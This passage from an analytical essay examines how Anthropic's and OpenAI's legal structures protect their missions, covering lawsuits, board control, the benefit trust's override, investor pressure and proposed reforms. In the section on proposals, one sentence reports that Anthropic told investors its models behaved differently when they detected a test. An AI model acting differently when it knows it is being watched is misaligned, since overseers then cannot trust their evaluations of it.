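The trustees could neglect the mission too, and then somebody would have to sue them. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), John Morley and colleagues wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held "a sufficient percentage" of the equity for long enough. The passage, as quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, does not give the percentage or the length of time, and the agreement was still not public in early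 October 2026, according to loops.

Neither of these enforcers represents the public. The trustees are supposed to watch the company, and its investors have an obvious reason to sue trustees whose caution costs them money. Investors seem less likely to sue trustees for being too relaxed about safety.

### Securities claims

Investors could also sue under federal securities law, arguing that a company misled them about its mission. The section 367 threshold would not apply to such a claim. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue over a materially false registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5 covers false statements more widely, including in private sales of OpenAI's stock, but it requires the plaintiff to show intent or recklessness.

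If Anthropic's registration statement described safety tests that the company had skipped, and the shares fell from $83 to $60 when the news came out, Section 11 claims could reach $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion across the 980 million shares in the main offering (excluding the underwriters' option to buy more). Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that something else caused part of the fall. Directors could also be liable unless they showed that they had investigated properly, and a Delaware exculpation clause would not protect them against a federal claim.

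But a general mission statement is a poor basis for such a suit. Judges tend to treat broad aspirations as puffery, talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, and Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. Anthropic's statement that it strives to "help bring humanity safely" into an era of powerful AI probably belongs in the same category. Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious have an even weaker case, because Anthropic disclosed the duty to balance on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before they bought.

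Investors must also have lost money to bring a securities suit. If Anthropic quietly became less careful and earned more as a result, its shares would probably rise, and nobody would have damages to claim. A suit becomes practical only after an accident or scandal has lowered the share price, and any compensation goes to the investors. The threat of a suit gives both companies a reason to avoid false claims about safety, but they can avoid them by promising less.

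## Whether control arrangements protect the mission, and proposals for stronger ones

Because lawsuits do little to protect the mission, most scholars who study Anthropic and OpenAI pay more attention to who controls them. A company can give up PBC status quite easily. Until 2020, Delaware required holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve before a PBC could drop its stated benefit or merge into a company without one. Now, as with an ordinary charter amendment, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it.

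For its mission to last, a PBC therefore needs a mission lock, a legal arrangement that stops its owners or managers from dropping the mission. Because a charter amendment has to start with the board, the obvious way to build a lock is to control who sits on the board, as both companies have done.

### OpenAI's lock

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so it could remove directors who proposed to weaken the mission before any stockholder voted. It can also veto changes to the mission, and its safety committee can halt a release even if the company's board wants to go ahead. Investors can't override the Foundation or its committee on any of these decisions.

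The weak point is that all but two of the Foundation's directors can sit on both boards, so the people deciding whether to veto a change could mostly be the people who proposed it. If they didn't veto it, the main remaining obstacle would be the attorneys general, who get 21 days' notice and might have to go to court to stop it.

Separating the boards completely would cause a different problem, because a Foundation director who also attends the company's board meetings at least hears about a risky release early. Gad Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that outsiders who are supposed to guard a company's mission often know too little about its products to spot a danger.

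### Anthropic's lock

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders share control. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the final prospectus requires extra approval for one of the trust's four board seats. This fits Ortutay's account of a seventh seat that the founders can probably influence. The trust can also remove the directors it elects, a power the founders' general vote doesn't include.

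Suppose the founders wanted to delete the benefit to humanity from the charter. Under Delaware's default rule, their 50.1% would carry the stockholder vote alone, but four of the seven directors would first have to propose the change. The founders elect three, so the seventh director would decide. The trust's share has no vote on general matters, so unless the charter gives the trust a separate veto, it could stop the change only through its directors.

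Removing the seventh director might not help the trust either. Loops found that the chief executive could break a tied board vote under the charter in force before the listing. If that rule survived, an empty seventh seat would let Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the founders, decide tied votes.

The founders' vote also gives the mission strong protection against investors, for as long as the founders want to use it. The trust's directors can't change the mission without the founders' agreement, and nobody can buy enough stock to outvote the founders. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

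It is harder to work out who can end the trust. Before the listing, the charter allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes, so loops concluded that any way of overriding the trust must be in its unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described such a mechanism, which let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power.

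Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust and described it for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, call it a "failsafe". They argue that the trust is an experiment and that somebody needs a way to fix it if it goes badly wrong. That worry is reasonable, because the trustees choose their own successors. But the same power could be used to disable the trust when it is working as intended.

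The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the preliminary prospectus as giving that power to the founders and employees together. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which the employees' Class E stock can vote. If Mowshowitz is right, Fried and Reiter's account, which predates the listing, is out of date on this point. They describe the kill switch as protection for investors, but outside investors now hold only a minority of the general vote.

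### Whether profit wins anyway

The usual criticism of these arrangements is that the guardians will give way when a lot of money is at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to cut the safety budget. A stockholder who dislikes the plan knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she may as well sell for the extra $10. Enough others do the same for the bid to succeed. A board that expects such a bid cuts the safety budget itself.

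Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could prevent this with unequal voting rights, boards like those of charitable foundations, or restrictions in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI have used versions of all three. The Harvard chapter objects that these measures restrain stockholders but not "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers with a large stake in the company's profits.

The main evidence comes from OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had forced his return. The board had full legal control of the company, but it couldn't run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power.

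Weiss argues more generally that whoever supplies the money, computing power or knowledge a startup needs has informal control over it, whatever its charter provides. Even guardians who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

Anthropic's position after the listing supports some of this. Zinner puts its long-term spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of September 30. Some suppliers own nonvoting stock and have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. The offering and a private sale alongside it left Anthropic with about $117 billion in new cash, so for now it can probably risk displeasing a backer.

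Employees may be the bigger risk. If they can join the founders in overruling the trust, Anthropic has given a formal vote to one of the groups the Harvard chapter raises concerns about. Some employees surely joined for the mission, but a great deal of their money also depends on the share price.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary corporation, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their structure. Anthropic may have departed from this pattern at least once. In a letter quoted by Gadinis (2026), its founders told investors that they had held back their most capable model until its safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue". This is the company's own account, and Gadinis also thinks Anthropic's business depends on the trust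 of banks, insurers and drugmakers, so caution may have been profitable in the long run.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may be too weak, but they are more interested in the danger of guardians who answer to nobody. Such guardians might harm both investors and their own mission, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

One proposal for stronger control arrangements is modeled on Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a separate board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

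In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, against the board's wishes.

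Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors fired Altman, apparently in part because they thought the mission required it, and nearly destroyed the company. Altman returned, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually quit to start potential competitors.

Three companies are too few to establish how often guardians fail, and Fried and Reiter concede that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely. The two failures can also be interpreted differently. Unilever had other troubles at the time, including a failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the dispute with Ben & Jerry's can't explain all of its losses. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever still controlled operations, which could support giving guardians more power. OpenAI's board publicly blamed Altman's lack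 of candor, so his firing may not be a clear case of directors putting safety ahead of investors. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The Harvard chapter cites the same OpenAI episode as evidence that guardians are too weak. The two readings are compatible, since OpenAI's directors had enough power to start a crisis but not enough to get their way. More legal power would not have solved that problem, because the employees could still have left.

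### The Pentagon dispute

Goldblatt doubts that legal structure matters much in a crisis. His test case is the February 2026 confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic held out even though it risked losing substantial business. OpenAI, which has the more elaborate mission lock, did not visibly resist the government's demands. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

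The dispute is still in the courts. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

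Goldblatt is right that no rule about directors' duties made Anthropic resist. Still, one dispute involving two companies can't show whether leadership or structure made the difference, because structure helps determine which leaders keep their jobs. A chief executive who confronts the government is less likely to be fired if angry investors can't replace the board. The founders' share now gives Anthropic's leaders even more job security, and it would do so even if they lost their conviction.

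### Proposals

Some of the proposed reforms would give outsiders more information. Gadinis thinks Anthropic is good at writing rules for itself and explaining how it applies them, but weaker at monitoring its own failures. He points to corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew about the problem well before anyone else. Anthropic has warned investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. Gadinis therefore argues for outside evaluators, who could report a failure that managers would prefer to hide.

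Both companies have started to give such evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations. The agreements allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

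An evaluator's report could make the duty to balance more useful, since directors who ignored the report would find it harder to show that they were informed. But evaluators can't stop a release, and they depend on the company for access.

Companies could also improve their own reporting. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) already goes beyond Delaware's minimum. The company plans to publish one every year, and the first ends with a commentary from the trust. But Anthropic chose the report's five goals and assessed its own progress. The model benefit corporation statute that B Lab has promoted to state legislatures requires companies to report publicly every year and to measure their performance against a third party's standard, both of which Delaware leaves optional.

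An outside standard would stop a board from choosing the criteria by which it is judged, and an audit would add a check on the facts. But a good standard is hard to find. Auditors can count safety tests, but there is no accepted measure of whether a model benefited humanity, and a company could satisfy a poor standard while its conduct got worse. In October, loops made an easier request, asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement so that outsiders can see how the override works.

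Stricter duties would directly address the weakness of balancing. For example, OpenAI could extend its mission-only rule to lobbying, one of the gaps Not For Private Gain criticizes. Its directors could then no longer oppose a safety law simply because it would cost stockholders money. Adopting even OpenAI's current rule would be a big change for Anthropic.

The main drawback would be difficulty raising money and hiring. Weiss warns that unusual structures can drive away the capital and talent that responsible companies need. Anthropic's offering suggests that investors will accept a very unusual structure from a company growing this fast, but a smaller startup might not get the same terms. Under a stricter duty, judges would also still have no benchmark for what benefits humanity, a problem Goldblatt raises.

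Wider standing would let more people sue to enforce a company's public benefit. B Lab's model statute lets a company's charter name people besides stockholders and directors who may bring such suits. If Delaware adopted something similar, Anthropic could name the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which currently can't sue over how directors balance the mission against other interests. A broader rule might let users or safety groups sue. Wider standing would also bring more litigation, including suits from people who think a company is being too cautious, and would achieve little unless the legislature narrowed the safe harbor too.

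The model statute also requires a two-thirds vote to give up benefit corporation status, as Delaware's did until 2020. Restoring that rule would make little difference at OpenAI, where the Foundation already has a veto. At Anthropic, the founders could no longer carry the stockholder vote with their special share alone and would also need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they own. But a harder amendment rule also makes mistakes harder to correct, which is the concern that led the trust's designers to include a failsafe. It might also discourage some companies from becoming PBCs.

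None of this would change what employees and investors stand to gain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recommends paying attention to everyone who holds equity, which suggests limiting how much of the profit they can collect. OpenAI tried this with its old caps on returns, which the Not For Private Gain campaign wanted to keep. Weiss is skeptical of caps because they do little to restrain a cloud company that invests mainly to sell computing power or get early access to technology. Caps can also make investors less willing to give up revenue now for a later benefit, because they have less to gain if the company does very well. A company that caps its employees' pay also has to compete for researchers with rivals that don't.

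Reforms at one or two companies also don't bind their competitors. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a guarded company gives up for its mission. Goldblatt concludes that corporate structure can at best make failures visible and costly enough for someone outside to respond, and he looks to federal regulation for that response. Such rules could bind Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, but he thinks the necessary framework doesn't yet exist.
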